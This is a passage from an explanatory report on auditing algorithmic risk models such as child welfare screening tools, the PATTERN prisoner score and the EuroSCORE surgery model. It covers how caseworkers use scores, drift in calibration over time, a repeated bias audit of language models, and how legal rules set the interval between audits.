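A change after August 2016 isn't necessarily a result of the tool, as the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) acknowledges in a review of the research. The review describes an evaluation that found the county opened 20% fewer cases for neglect reports after it introduced the tool. But case openings fell about as much for abuse reports, which the law requires the county to investigate whatever the score. Something else may have caused both declines.

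Rittenhouse and colleagues used abuse reports in the same way to study removals. They estimate that the tool cut the racial gap in removals by 1.7 percentage points, or about half, though the 95% interval just includes zero. They couldn't use this check for the decision to investigate, because the county investigates every abuse report. The evidence about screening decisions is therefore weaker, although it helps that the gap shrank most where the software selects an investigation by default.

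Rittenhouse and colleagues disclose that the county hired two of them to build the tool, so theirs is not a third-party evaluation, although the county did not commission the analysis.

During the tool's first year, a software fault gave some families the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it.

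### What caseworkers do with a score

Screening statistics show what staff decided but not how the score influenced them. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyzed recordings of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, in which teams of caseworkers discussed 207 maltreatment reports. The county had a similar tool that also gave scores from 1 to 20. Some teams, chosen at random, could look up the score after discussing a report and forming a first opinion.

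The teams were pleased when a score matched their opinion. They passed over scores in the middle, because a 12 didn't help them decide whether to investigate. One caseworker called it "a very neutral number for me".

If a score contradicted the team's opinion, team members usually explained it away. They thought the tool gave too much weight to a family's history or to particular facts, such as a parent's drinking, or didn't account for the circumstances. The researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision. In both, the team had decided against a new investigation and reconsidered after seeing a score of 16 or 20. Across all the reports, scores and decisions were not significantly associated.

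Some of these explanations were reasonable. The tool didn't use the current allegation, so it could give a low score to a child who had just been injured. But the caseworkers often guessed at how it worked, and some admitted they hadn't read the training materials. The recordings come from a single county soon after it introduced the tool, and everyone knew researchers were watching. With more experience, the teams might have used the scores differently.

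Staff in another Colorado county seem to have benefited from a similar tool without following its scores. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomized trial of 4,681 cases there. Teams with access to the score investigated about as often as teams without it, but children in their cases had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries.

The teams with access to the tool did not investigate high-scoring children more often. Their notes suggest that, because they had the score, they didn't need to search through a family's history and could think about what had changed recently. An auditor who judged the tool by how often staff followed it would have missed this benefit.

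In a third trial, of 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, supervisors did act on high scores (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026, *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*). When supervisors saw the score, more of the children at highest risk went into foster care or received services, and there were fewer later reports of maltreatment. Some of that drop may have occurred because children in foster care were no longer at home.

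### Designs that can measure an effect

To measure a model's effect, an auditor has to estimate what would have happened without it. These designs all do this by finding a suitable comparison group:

| Design | Who is compared | What the auditor needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized trial | Cases or staff with and without the score, chosen by lottery | The owner's agreement to withhold some scores, and outcomes for both groups | Staff who have seen scores may also change how they treat other cases |
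| Staggered introduction | Offices that have the model and offices still waiting for it | Start dates, and records from all offices before and after | Offices that start early may differ from the rest |
| Comparison around a threshold | People just above and just below it | Exact scores, the threshold on each date, and outcomes | The result applies only to people near the threshold |
| Before and after, with a comparison group | Cases that the model could affect and cases that it couldn't | Older records, preferably with scores calculated afterward | Something else may have changed for only one group |

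A randomized trial gives the strongest evidence, and it can measure the effect on people at every level of risk. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster trial, which randomly assigns the model to doctors rather than to patients. This prevents a doctor from applying what she learned from one patient's score to a patient without one. But patients of the same doctor tend to have similar outcomes, so a cluster trial needs more of them. Even a trial that randomized individuals would need about 2,300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in rearrests from 40% to 36%.

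Staggered introduction is easier for an owner to accept because every office eventually gets the model. If a lottery decides the order, this design is nearly as good as a trial. Otherwise the auditor has to assume that the early and late offices would have followed similar trends without the model. Studies of adoption can cover far more places than a trial. Eiermann (2024), in *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact*, used data from 121 counties in eight states and found that adopting such tools reduced confirmed maltreatment among investigated children by about 1%. That result is hard to interpret because confirmations fall both when fewer children are harmed and when investigators miss more of the harm.

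An accident sometimes makes it possible to compare decisions made with and without the model. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) studied a large county whose software could display the score in morning screening sessions but not in afternoon ones. An auditor should ask the owner about such faults, because they may have created the only periods when staff worked without the model.

For PATTERN, an auditor could compare how often men just below and just above the low-risk threshold are arrested after release. On the general scale, a man with 39 points is low risk and a man with 40 is medium risk, and only the first can get the extra time credits. But prisoners can lower their scores by completing courses, so those who end up just below the threshold may be more motivated than those just above it. Using each man's first score would largely solve this, because he gets it before he has had much chance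 to take courses. The comparison would show how a low rating affects men near the threshold, but not whether the Bureau makes better decisions with PATTERN than without it.

None of these designs requires the model's code, and neither code nor documentation can replace a comparison group. An auditor reading the code of the two Colorado tools could not have learned that caseworkers in one county would rarely change their minds, or that children in the other would have fewer injuries. Documents can sometimes rule out a benefit by showing that nobody looks at the scores. About a third of Wisconsin's school districts, for example, did not regularly log on to the dropout system.

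### The case against individual predictions

Some researchers think that institutions should not make decisions about people by predicting what they will do. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue that systems used this way share flaws that are hard to fix with better technology and that cancel out their promised benefits. They would therefore treat every such system as illegitimate unless its developer can explain how it avoids the flaws. They tested their argument by reviewing 387 reports, articles and other sources.

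A risk score estimates who is likely to have a bad outcome, but not who would benefit from help. A student who is almost certain to drop out may be harder to help than one at moderate risk. If help works equally well for everyone at substantial risk, finding the riskiest people has little value.

Perdomo and colleagues argue that Wisconsin could have sent the money for extra help to struggling schools without scoring any students. They trained one model on all the available facts about students and another only on facts about their schools and districts. Of the 11% of students whom each model considered most at risk, 61% graduated on time in the first group and 68% in the second. If extra help raises any such student's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points, giving it to either group produces the same number of extra graduates.

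This result assumes that both groups would benefit equally, which Perdomo and colleagues couldn't test directly. Selecting students by school also overlooks struggling students in good schools. About 10% of the students they tested were outside the group selected by school, even though the full model gave them less than a 90% chance of graduating. Perdomo and colleagues also warn that the result may not apply in places with a different social geography, such as New York City.

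Defenders of prediction reply that someone has to make these decisions, and that unaided human judgment should have to pass the same test. Before Allegheny County had its tool, screeners ordered investigations in almost half of the lowest-risk cases and dismissed one in four of the highest-risk ones, according to the county's Department of Human Services. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the screeners if the tool defined which cases were high risk, since they may have had information that the tool didn't use.

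A better comparison uses what happened to the children later. Rittenhouse and colleagues estimate that, before the tool was introduced, reports involving Black children were 9 to 10 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than reports involving white children with the same potential for future maltreatment. Afterward, the difference was 6 to 7 points. They measured that potential by whether a child left at home entered foster care within six months, which is an imperfect proxy for harm. Still, the estimate is evidence that people deciding without the tool treated similar children differently.

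This reply is a good reason not to assume that decisions improve when an agency abandons its model. But a model can be better than unaided judgment and still be worse than a simpler alternative, such as funding struggling schools or hiring more caseworkers. The owner should have to show that the model is worth using, because the owner chose to introduce it and can usually arrange a trial. Grimon and Mills showed that a trial is possible even in child protection, where withholding a useful score could put a child in danger. Their evidence supports giving scores to people who remain free to disagree with them, but not basing decisions on the score alone. Their simulations suggest that the algorithm alone would have done worse than caseworkers who could consult it.

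## Why a result may not hold at another time or place

The last of the six claims behind the word "validated" is that the other five will stay true. An audit can't test this directly, because it uses records from the past and often from only one place. But an auditor can find out how much similar results have varied between places and years.

### The argument that no model is ever "validated"

In their 2023 paper, Van Calster and colleagues argue that nobody should call a prediction model validated:

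1. Populations differ from place to place.
2. People in different places also measure the inputs and the outcome differently.
3. Populations and measurements both change over time.
4. A model's accuracy depends on all of these, so a test shows only how well it worked in one place at one time.

In a study of women with ovarian tumors at 17 centers in seven countries, the average age at the nine largest centers ranged from 43 to 56. The tumor was malignant in 26% of women at specialist cancer centers and 10% at the others, so a model with the same error rates everywhere would have a much lower positive predictive value outside the specialist centers.

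A model may rely on patterns in how one hospital works that don't hold at another. A neural network that looked for fractures in hip X-rays had an AUC of 0.78. When researchers tested it on fracture patients and similar patients without fractures, the AUC fell to 0.67. When they also matched the X-rays on how the hospital had taken them, including the scanner model and the urgency of the order, it fell to 0.52, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. The network had apparently learned which scanners and orders were associated with fractures, which would be little help in a hospital with one scanner.

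More careful measurement can also make a model less accurate, because the developer fitted its weights to the less careful kind.

The premises are well supported, but the conclusion is partly about how to use the word "validated". Van Calster and colleagues call good results in tens of recent tests across varied settings "important and reassuring", but still no 100% guarantee. They also accept that a good calibration curve with a narrow interval can show that the predictions were right in the setting tested. Requiring a guarantee is too strict to be useful, because no test of anything guarantees the same result elsewhere. An auditor could therefore keep the word if the report always gives the place and dates of the test and how much results have varied elsewhere.

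### What to expect at a new hospital

The Covid-19 model whose poor calibration came up earlier shows how large this variation can be. De Jong, Rousset and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical prediction models for mortality in patients with covid-19*, combined patient records from many hospitals to test such models. Van Calster and colleagues report how widely the results for this one varied across its 24 groups of patients:

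| Measure | Average | 95% prediction interval | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.77 | 0.63 to 0.87 | 1 |
| Observed-to-expected ratio | 0.65 | 0.23 to 1.89 | 1 |
| Calibration slope | 0.50 | 0.34 to 0.66 | 1 |

A prediction interval is the range where the result for a new group of patients would probably fall. A confidence interval for the average result keeps shrinking as researchers add more groups, but the prediction interval stays wide if the groups really differ.

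If the model predicted 100 deaths at a new hospital, the actual number could plausibly be anywhere from 23 to 189. Two audits at different hospitals could therefore both be correct even if one found as many deaths as the model predicted and the other found almost twice as many.

The calibration slope's whole range, by contrast, is below 1. The model's predictions were too extreme almost everywhere, so a large enough test at nearly any hospital would have revealed this. A single audit can therefore be enough to reject a model, even when it isn't enough to approve it for use elsewhere.

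Covid-19 is probably an extreme case, since treatment and admissions changed quickly during the pandemic. But a thyroid cancer model had a similar problem at a new site. *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* reports an AUC of nearly 0.90 there, but a calibration slope of 0.30 and an observed-to-expected ratio of 0.61.

### Heart surgery in Britain and Ireland

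EuroSCORE uses facts such as a patient's age and recent heart attacks to estimate the chance of dying in the hospital after heart surgery. Van Calster and colleagues summarize a study of 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011:

| | Start of the period | End of the period |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted mortality | 5.6% | 7.6% |
| Observed mortality | 4.1% | 2.8% |
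| Observed-to-expected ratio | 0.73 | 0.37 |

The AUC varied between 0.79 and 0.85 with no systematic decline.

Predicted mortality rose because the patients were older and more of them had recently had a heart attack. If these risk factors had remained as dangerous, observed mortality would have risen in proportion, from 4.1% to about 5.6%. Instead it fell to 2.8%, so patients were about half as likely to die as earlier patients with the same predicted risk.

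Better anesthesia, surgery and aftercare may explain much of this, and may also have made surgeons more willing to operate on high-risk patients. Better records could also explain some of the rise in predicted risk. Van Calster and colleagues note that introducing a model can improve the measurement of its inputs, and a hospital that records more risk factors will get higher scores for the same patients.

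Errors like these matter when people use a model to judge hospitals. Suppose a hospital's patients had the average predicted risk of 7.6%, and 5% of them died. The hospital would seem to have a third fewer deaths than expected, although its death rate was nearly twice the 2.8% for all hospitals.

The gap widened further among older patients. According to *Cardiac surgery in older patients*, a study of national data from 2002 to 2016, average predicted mortality for patients in their seventies rose from 7.9% to 10.6% while observed mortality fell from 5.1% to 3.0%. The ratio of observed to predicted deaths therefore fell from 0.65 to 0.28.

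The people who run EuroSCORE published the original model in 1999, recalibrated it in 2010 as EuroSCORE II, and wrote twelve years later that it needed recalibrating again. A third version is in development.

### Why ranking survives when calibration doesn't

Many risk models, including the later versions of EuroSCORE, use logistic regression:

log odds of death = *a* + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

Each *x* is a fact about the patient, each *b* is the weight of that fact, and *a* is the baseline for all patients. If surgery becomes safer for all patients, the true value of *a* falls. Everyone's log odds fall by the same amount, so the ranking of patients by risk stays the same.

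If better care halves everyone's odds of death, a 20% risk falls to about 11% and a 5% risk to about 2.6%. A model that still predicts 20% and 5% ranks these patients correctly, but its predictions are nearly twice their actual risks.

The model also ranks people in the same order if all its weights become too large by the same proportion, though its calibration slope then falls below 1. It ranks people less accurately when some weights become too large or too small relative to others, or when the data it receives about people are wrong.

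Some of EuroSCORE's weights did change relative to others. *Dynamic prediction modeling approaches for cardiac surgery* (Hickey, Grant and colleagues, 2013) found that the urgency of an operation added about as much risk as before, but that surgery on the aorta in the chest had become less dangerous than the old model assumed. Lowering every prediction by the same factor would still leave the model overestimating the risk of aortic surgery relative to other operations. These changes were too small, or affected too few patients, to cause a lasting fall in the AUC.

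### Kidney injury in veterans' hospitals

*Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017) tested whether some types of model last longer than others, using seven models that estimated which patients would develop a kidney injury in the hospital. The researchers built all seven from 2003 admissions to US veterans' hospitals, then tested them on admissions from each of the next nine years.

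The AUCs stayed at roughly 0.75, but all seven models increasingly overestimated risk. The share of patients with a kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. A model that kept predicting 7.7% on average would have had an observed-to-expected ratio of 0.81 by the end, a much smaller error than EuroSCORE's.

The overestimate grew over time for the regression models but stayed small for the neural network and the random forest, which averages many decision trees. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (Davis, 2017), a thesis, also covers models for deaths within 30 days of admission. In that thesis, L2-penalized logistic regression, which keeps the model's weights small, drifted about as little as the random forest.

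Other studies found the opposite. The review *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models* cites research on hospital readmissions in which logistic regression kept a calibration slope of about 1 in later periods, while random forests and another tree-based method had slopes of 0.88 to 0.93. An auditor therefore shouldn't assume that a model is safe from drift because of the method used to build it.

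### Four hospital systems that nobody had changed

Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems in one large healthcare organization for 18 to 24 months. Their developers did not retrain them or change a threshold during that time. These are the results for the system that predicted transfers to intensive care and the one that predicted bad outcomes from scans:

| | Before use | First six months | Later |
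|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care: AUC | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Intensive care: calibration slope | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Scans: AUC | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Scans: calibration slope | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

The intensive care system's calibration worsened well before its AUC did, which is a common pattern, and the same happened with a sepsis model in the study. But the scan system's AUC fell by 0.07, so an auditor can't assume that a model's risk ranking will stay as accurate as it was.

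The loss of calibration was more closely associated with missing inputs, late data and changes in which facts were available, and had little to do with changes in patients' demographics. For example, the model might run before a nurse had finished the notes or the laboratory had returned a result. Missing facts can also affect the ranking of patients, because they raise or lower only some patients' scores.

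These are associations in one organization, so they don't prove that missing data caused the decline. Some of the gap may not be drift, because if the validation records were more complete than the live data, the models would have done worse from the first day of use.

### A changed world and a changed model

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) defines two kinds of drift that can occur without any change to the model. Feature drift is a change in how common different inputs are, as when heart patients become older on average. Concept drift is a change in how often people with the same inputs have the outcome, as when surgery gets safer.

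They also distinguish changes in people from changes in how a computer system records them. In their example, a music streaming service predicts which customers will cancel. Customers who listen less are more likely to leave, so a real drop in listening means more cancellations. But if the service fails to match customers with their listening records, the data can show the same drop. The model then predicts cancellations by people who are listening as much as ever.

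An auditor can't tell from the inputs alone which of these happened. The company may need to retrain the model in the first case, but in the second it should repair the data, because retraining on the faulty records would leave the fault in place.

| What changed | Example | What an auditor needs to check again |
|---|---|---|
| The mix of people | Heart patients are older | Accuracy for the new mix |
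| The risk for people with the same facts | Surgery is safer | Calibration, and the weights of individual facts |
| How facts reach the model | Laboratory results arrive late | The data, then accuracy |
| The model | A vendor installs a new version | Everything that depends on the model's output |

The model can also cause changes in the world, because when people act on its scores, they can change the outcomes, as in the hospital examples in the previous section.

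### An audit of language models repeated over 13 months

When another company runs a model, it can change the model without the user knowing. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) tested how long audit results hold for such models. It covered large language models, the kind behind chatbots, from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek, Mistral and, starting in 2026, Anthropic.

Each model read a startup's pitch and a short profile of its founder, then decided whether to invest and how much. The pitch stayed the same within each comparison. The founder's name suggested a gender and one of six origins, and the profile named either an elite university, such as Harvard, or a less prestigious one, such as the University of Utah. One run of the audit used 216 combinations of these facts 25 times each, producing 5,400 answers. Facchini ran the audit in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, collecting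 248,400 answers in all.

One result that lasted was the advantage for founders from elite universities, who got more money in all 16 runs that used the original pitch. In October 2026, Facchini also tested six models on six pitches each. The advantage was statistically significant in 33 of the 36 combinations, and the three exceptions all came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

The models themselves did not last. By September 2026, two of the four original models had been retired and Facchini could no longer reach a third through the same service. Only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under its old name, which included a date and was supposed to identify a fixed version. It got exactly the same prompts in both years, but its answers differed:

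| GPT-4.1 | September 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra investment for an elite university | €16,950 | €12,966 |
| Same, in standard deviations | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Advantage of French over white American names, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.00 |

The overall pattern of nine such effects changed by more than chance would explain. But when Facchini corrected for multiple tests and allowed for the possibility that other names would have given different results, no single change was statistically significant. Five weeks later, there was no detectable further change in the model's answers.

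The newer models also favored elite founders, but sometimes in a different way. DeepSeek's old model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than other founders, and its successor funded them 33 points more often. Among founders who got funding, the elite founders' advantage shrank from €30,435 to €9,403, so an auditor who looked only at the size of investments would have reported an improvement.

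Facchini distinguishes "version drift", in which the provider runs the same model differently, from "product drift", in which the same name comes to refer to a different model. Google's changelog records a clear case of product drift, in which requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash have gone to Gemini 3.8 Flash since October 8, 2026. For GPT-4.1, the answers aren't enough to tell which kind of drift occurred, and Facchini had no record from 2025 of which model had actually answered.

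Facchini also read the documentation and contracts of the five providers and of the service that hosted DeepSeek. None of the contracts guarantees a stable model. The stated notice periods for retiring a generally available model range from none to six months. OpenAI and Mistral each gave three months' notice when their policies specified six. New York City, by contrast, lets employers rely on a bias audit of hiring software for up to a year.

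Facchini concludes that the bias persists across the whole class of models, but that the evidence applies to only one model and expires when the provider changes it. However, how long a finding lasts depends on how precise it is. The finding that the model favors founders from elite universities still held after a year, but the figure of €16,950 did not.

The study also gives better grounds for doubting old results than for estimating how long a result stays valid. Facchini developed the theory after collecting the first two rounds of data, and repeated each 2026 run only once. Between September and October 2026, the elite advantage in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations, although the model's name stayed the same. Either the model had changed or its results vary this much from one run to the next. Either way, an auditor who relied on a single run would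 have been too confident in the figure.

### How far this applies to a fixed formula

Facchini limits the theory to models that another company runs and can change. An organization that runs its own copy of a model decides when to change it. PATTERN is even simpler because its points are public, so nobody could change them secretly for long.

Findings about a model's accuracy can go out of date even when its formula stays the same. EuroSCORE's observed-to-expected ratio halved over ten years with the same formula. PATTERN's AUC has hardly changed from one group of former prisoners to the next, but its overprediction for Black men relative to white men has grown. The people in its latest revalidation left prison before the pandemic, which covered much of their three-year follow-up, so their arrest rates may be a poor guide to those of people leaving prison now.

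Many commercial risk models fall between PATTERN and a chatbot. For instance, both Epic and the hospital can change the newer sepsis model. An auditor should find out who can change the model and whether its users would know about a change.

### If nothing seems to have changed

Some good evidence supports the view that a stable model in a stable setting needs little rechecking. *Dynamics in cardiac surgery* (Van Dijk, Leeuwenberg and colleagues, 2023) tested EuroSCORE II on 103,404 operations in the Netherlands from 2013 to 2019. The share of operations planned in advance fell from 75% to 54%, yet the model's performance did not change substantially. Its ratio of observed to expected deaths ranged from 0.50 to 0.95 in different quarters. With an average of only 103 deaths per quarter, chance alone could move the ratio by about a fifth in either direction, so much of this variation may be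 noise.

A model can be consistently wrong, however, and its results in one place may not reveal its error in another. EuroSCORE II overestimated mortality in the Netherlands throughout those seven years. *External validation of EuroSCORE II, additive EuroSCORE, and the STS predicted risk* reports that the model underestimated mortality every year from 2019 to 2025 at a Latin American heart center 2,600 meters above sea level, where it predicted that 3.1% of patients would die and 7.9% did.

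Evidence can sometimes carry over between similar places. *Refitting EuroSCORE II for 120 day mortality* (2026) describes a version of the model refitted on 45,016 Dutch bypass operations. The refitted version was better calibrated than the original in a test on 16,374 Swedish operations.

Finding no significant change is not enough to show that a model is stable. The Latin American study found no significant trend in the ratio of observed to predicted deaths, which rose by an estimated 4% a year. But judging by the published p-value, the true trend could plausibly range from a fall of about 5% a year to a rise of about 14%. At those extremes, the ratio would fall by more than a quarter or more than double over six years.

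An equivalence test deals with this problem. The auditor chooses the largest change that would be harmless, then checks whether the data rule out anything larger. Facchini ran such tests on GPT-4.1's nine effects. Five passed with a limit of 0.2 standard deviations. None passed with a limit of 0.1, so the data could not rule out a change larger than that in any of the effects.

The owner of a risk model should show that the code and data sources have not changed, and that calibration has stayed within a chosen limit in several successive cohorts. A steady AUC isn't enough, and the evidence also has to cover the groups for which errors matter most.

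Facchini puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that an old audit result is still valid. This is reasonable for a model that its owner can change, because the owner knows about the changes. It is also reasonable for a fixed formula, though the owner has less to prove. A prison system that can show an unchanged formula and several years of steady, accurate results has met the burden for now. A critic who still suspects drift should have to point to a change, such as a new arrest policy or a different data source.

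## How to set the interval between audits

Some laws and regulators require audits at a fixed interval, such as every year, while others require a new audit after a particular event, usually a change to the model. A fixed interval doesn't depend on anyone noticing a change, but it treats stable and unstable models alike. Event triggers direct audits to the models that have changed, but they fail if nobody notices the change or the owner doesn't disclose it.

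### What six rules require

| Rule | When a new check is due | Who does it | What they check |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Step Act (PATTERN) | Every year | The Attorney General, through consultants | Whether scores predict recidivism, and whether similarly rated groups differ |
| New York City's Local Law 144 (hiring software) | Within a year of the last audit | An independent auditor | Selection rates by race and sex |
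| California Penal Code, section 1320.35 (pretrial tools) | At least every three years | The pretrial agency | Accuracy, reliability, and bias by gender, race or ethnicity |
| Federal Reserve guidance SR 11-7, from 2011 (bank models) | At least once a year, and after a material change | The bank | Whether the model works as intended |
| EU AI Act (high-risk systems) | After a "substantial modification" | Usually the supplier | Whether the system still meets the Act's requirements |
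| US Food and Drug Administration (medical devices) | When a significant change falls outside a plan approved in advance | The manufacturer, with the agency's review | Whether the changed device is safe and effective |

California's three-year limit between audits suits a small county. If police rearrest 30 people a year whom the county has released before trial, auditors will have about 90 rearrests to study after three years. A large county could record that many in weeks, so three years is a long time to wait to audit its tool.

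The bank guidance combined a yearly review with a trigger. But banks carry out these reviews themselves, so Lam and colleagues class them as self-assessments rather than external audits. Regulators also now insist less on the yearly interval. In October 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, told community banks that it doesn't require them to validate their models every year.

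The EU AI Act sets no fixed interval for reassessing most systems. It requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, which is a change that the supplier did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. For most high-risk uses, including hiring and policing, the supplier does both assessments. An outside body is involved mainly when the AI is part of a product that already needs outside approval, such as many medical devices. These duties do not apply yet, because an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

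The Food and Drug Administration lets a manufacturer submit a plan for future changes for approval along with the device. The plan describes each change, how the company will test it, and what could go wrong. For example, the company might plan to retrain a model every year on data from new patients and release the result only if it passes agreed tests. If the agency approves the plan, the company needs no new application for those changes. In effect, the agency audits the procedure for updating the model instead of every update.

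Both of these rules apply only when the model changes. EuroSCORE, the heart surgery model, increasingly overestimated deaths because surgery got safer while its formula stayed the same. Safer surgery would not have counted as a modification under either rule. The EU Act separately requires suppliers to monitor high-risk systems after selling them, but the supplier is again checking its own product.

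For language models that another company runs, Facchini proposes repeating audits when the model changes rather than on a fixed schedule. Providers would have to announce changes and identify the version that produced each answer. Auditors could then look up the version label in the logs without relying on an announcement. But GPT-4.1 gave different answers a year later under the same dated name, so a label helps only if the provider changes it with every update. It is also sensible to set a maximum interval between audits, since some changes may go unannounced.

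### New York City's yearly bias audit

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that employers use to screen applicants or choose whom to promote. The city's rules, as published by American Legal Publishing, bar employers from using such a tool "if more than one year has passed since the most recent bias audit". The auditor must calculate each group's selection rate and its impact ratio, which is that rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. The rules don't set a minimum impact ratio.

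*Null Compliance* (2024) describes this as the first law in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms. It calls them "disparate impact" audits instead, because they measure only one kind of bias and only by race and gender. They don't test predictive validity. A tool that picked applicants at random would have good impact ratios every year but be useless for finding good employees.

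An auditor can check selection rates without outcome data, so a yearly audit is easy to arrange. To test whether the software picks people who do the job well, the auditor would have to wait until the new employees had worked for a while, and would have no performance data for rejected applicants.

The law took effect in July 2023. The New York State Comptroller examined how the city enforced it over the next two years and concluded in December 2025 that enforcement was "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* reports that the city's consumer and worker protection agency reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. It also reports that staff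 on the city's complaint line correctly routed only three of the 12 calls investigators made about the law.

The agency had received two complaints in two years. This is weak evidence of compliance, because applicants often don't know that software has screened them. The Comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), adds that the agency had trouble identifying violations when employers neither disclosed their software nor posted an audit. A yearly audit deadline is hard to enforce when the regulator doesn't know which employers must meet it.

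Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every public audit they could find up to early November 2024. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, with audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500. After 16 months, the law had produced little evidence. The 2% figure doesn't measure how many companies broke the law, because some of those without audits may not use software that it covers.

DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city promised improvements. In *Don’t Try This in New York City*, an alert from November 2026, the law firm WilmerHale expects more aggressive enforcement from the agency in general because it has a new commissioner and more money and staff. The New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) orders research on how such tools affect employees. These steps may improve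 enforcement, but they don't add a test of whether the tools predict anything.

### Yearly reports on old releases

The First Step Act requires a test against real outcomes every year, but the outcome PATTERN predicts takes three years to observe. The last people in the August 2024 report left prison on September 30, 2019, almost five years before it was published. Their follow-up ended on September 30, 2022, and the report came out 23 months later.

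The department has also missed the yearly interval that the law requires. Its August 2024 report came 17 months after the previous one, and another 17 months had passed by January 2026, when GAO wrote that the department had validated the tool annually. GAO named the August 2024 report as the latest, and the Bureau of Prisons' own list of reports has no later one.

The wait for outcomes can't explain this. The National Institute of Justice said its next report would cover people released between October 2019 and September 2020, whose follow-up ended in September 2023. By the end of September 2026, three years had also passed for everyone released in the next three fiscal years, through September 2023. If the consultants could get the arrest records, they could in principle have analyzed four more years of releases.

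These releases matter because they include the first people the Bureau scored with PATTERN before they left prison. The institute expects the first of these reports to be hard to interpret, because the pandemic and the unrest of summer 2020 may have changed who was released and whom police arrested.

Evidence about the version now in use will take even longer. The Bureau introduced version 1.3 in May 2022, so the first full fiscal year of releases under it began in October 2022. The last people released that year completed their three years of follow-up in September 2026. If publication again takes 23 months, the report will appear in August 2028, more than six years after the Bureau introduced the version.

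The interval between audits is therefore different from the age of the evidence. If the department published a report every six months, each one would still describe people who had left prison years before. The extra reports would still be useful because each adds a new group of people. To get newer evidence, the department would have to publish sooner after the follow-up period ends or shorten that period.

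The institute already reports one-year outcomes alongside three-year ones. Among men released in fiscal year 2019, 28.5% had a new general event within one year and 46.8% within three, so about 60% of the men who had an event within three years had one in the first year. The gaps in prediction between racial groups were also similar after one year and after three. A preliminary report on one-year outcomes could therefore come out two years sooner. Such a report would be less useful for violence among women, since only 102 of the 285 women with a violent arrest had one in the first year.

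In the same Act, Congress set another reporting duty without allowing enough time for follow-up. It required the Attorney General to report on the Act's results, including recidivism rates, every year for five years from December 2020. GAO found that the Justice Department could not report some of these results because too little time had passed. The requirement then expired in 2025. GAO suggested extending it, but Congress had not acted as of March 2026, according to GAO's record of the suggestion. The duty to revalidate PATTERN each year has no such end date.

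### How many events an audit needs

An auditor also has to wait for enough events. Suppose a model predicts 100 deaths and its predictions are right on average. The actual number will still vary by chance, typically by about the square root of 100, or 10 deaths. In general, if *O* events occur and the outcome is rare, the 95% interval for the observed-to-expected ratio is roughly:

± 1.96/√*O*

To measure the ratio to within 20%, the auditor needs 1.96/√*O* = 0.2. The square root of *O* is then 9.8, so *O* is about 96.

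| Number of events | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 24 | ±40% |
| 43 | ±30% |
| 96 | ±20% |
| 384 | ±10% |
| 1,537 | ±5% |

When the outcome is rare, the number of people scored has little effect on the ratio's precision. A hospital with 1,000 patients and 96 deaths gets about as precise a ratio as one with 10,000 patients and 96 deaths. When the outcome is common, the formula overstates the number of events needed. At PATTERN's rate of 47% for men, about 51 events would be enough for a precision of ±20%.

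Reliably detecting a 20% change also takes more data than measuring the ratio to within 20%. If the predictions used to be right and the true ratio has fallen to 0.8, an auditor with 96 expected deaths has only about an even chance of getting a result clearly below 1. For an 80% chance, the auditor needs about 185, nearly twice as many.

The time it takes to reach 96 events varies enormously:

| Population | Events | Time needed for 96 |
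|---|---|---|
| Small surgical unit, 200 operations a year | 5.6 deaths a year | 17 years |
| Larger unit, 1,000 operations a year | 28 deaths a year | 3.4 years |
| Four of the larger units together | 112 deaths a year | 10 months |
| All heart surgery in the Netherlands | About 103 deaths a quarter | 3 months |
| Women leaving federal prison | 285 violent arrests per year of releases | 4 months of releases, plus follow-up |
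| Asian women leaving federal prison | 1 violent arrest per year of releases | 96 years of releases, plus follow-up |

*The surgical units are invented, with a death rate of 2.8%. The prison figures are for people released in fiscal year 2019.*

For PATTERN's main results, the wait for outcomes is a much bigger problem than the number of events. The opposite is true for surgery, because the hospital knows within weeks whether a patient survived but may need years to record enough deaths for an audit. An interval that makes sense for one model can therefore be pointless for another.

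### How fast a result goes out of date

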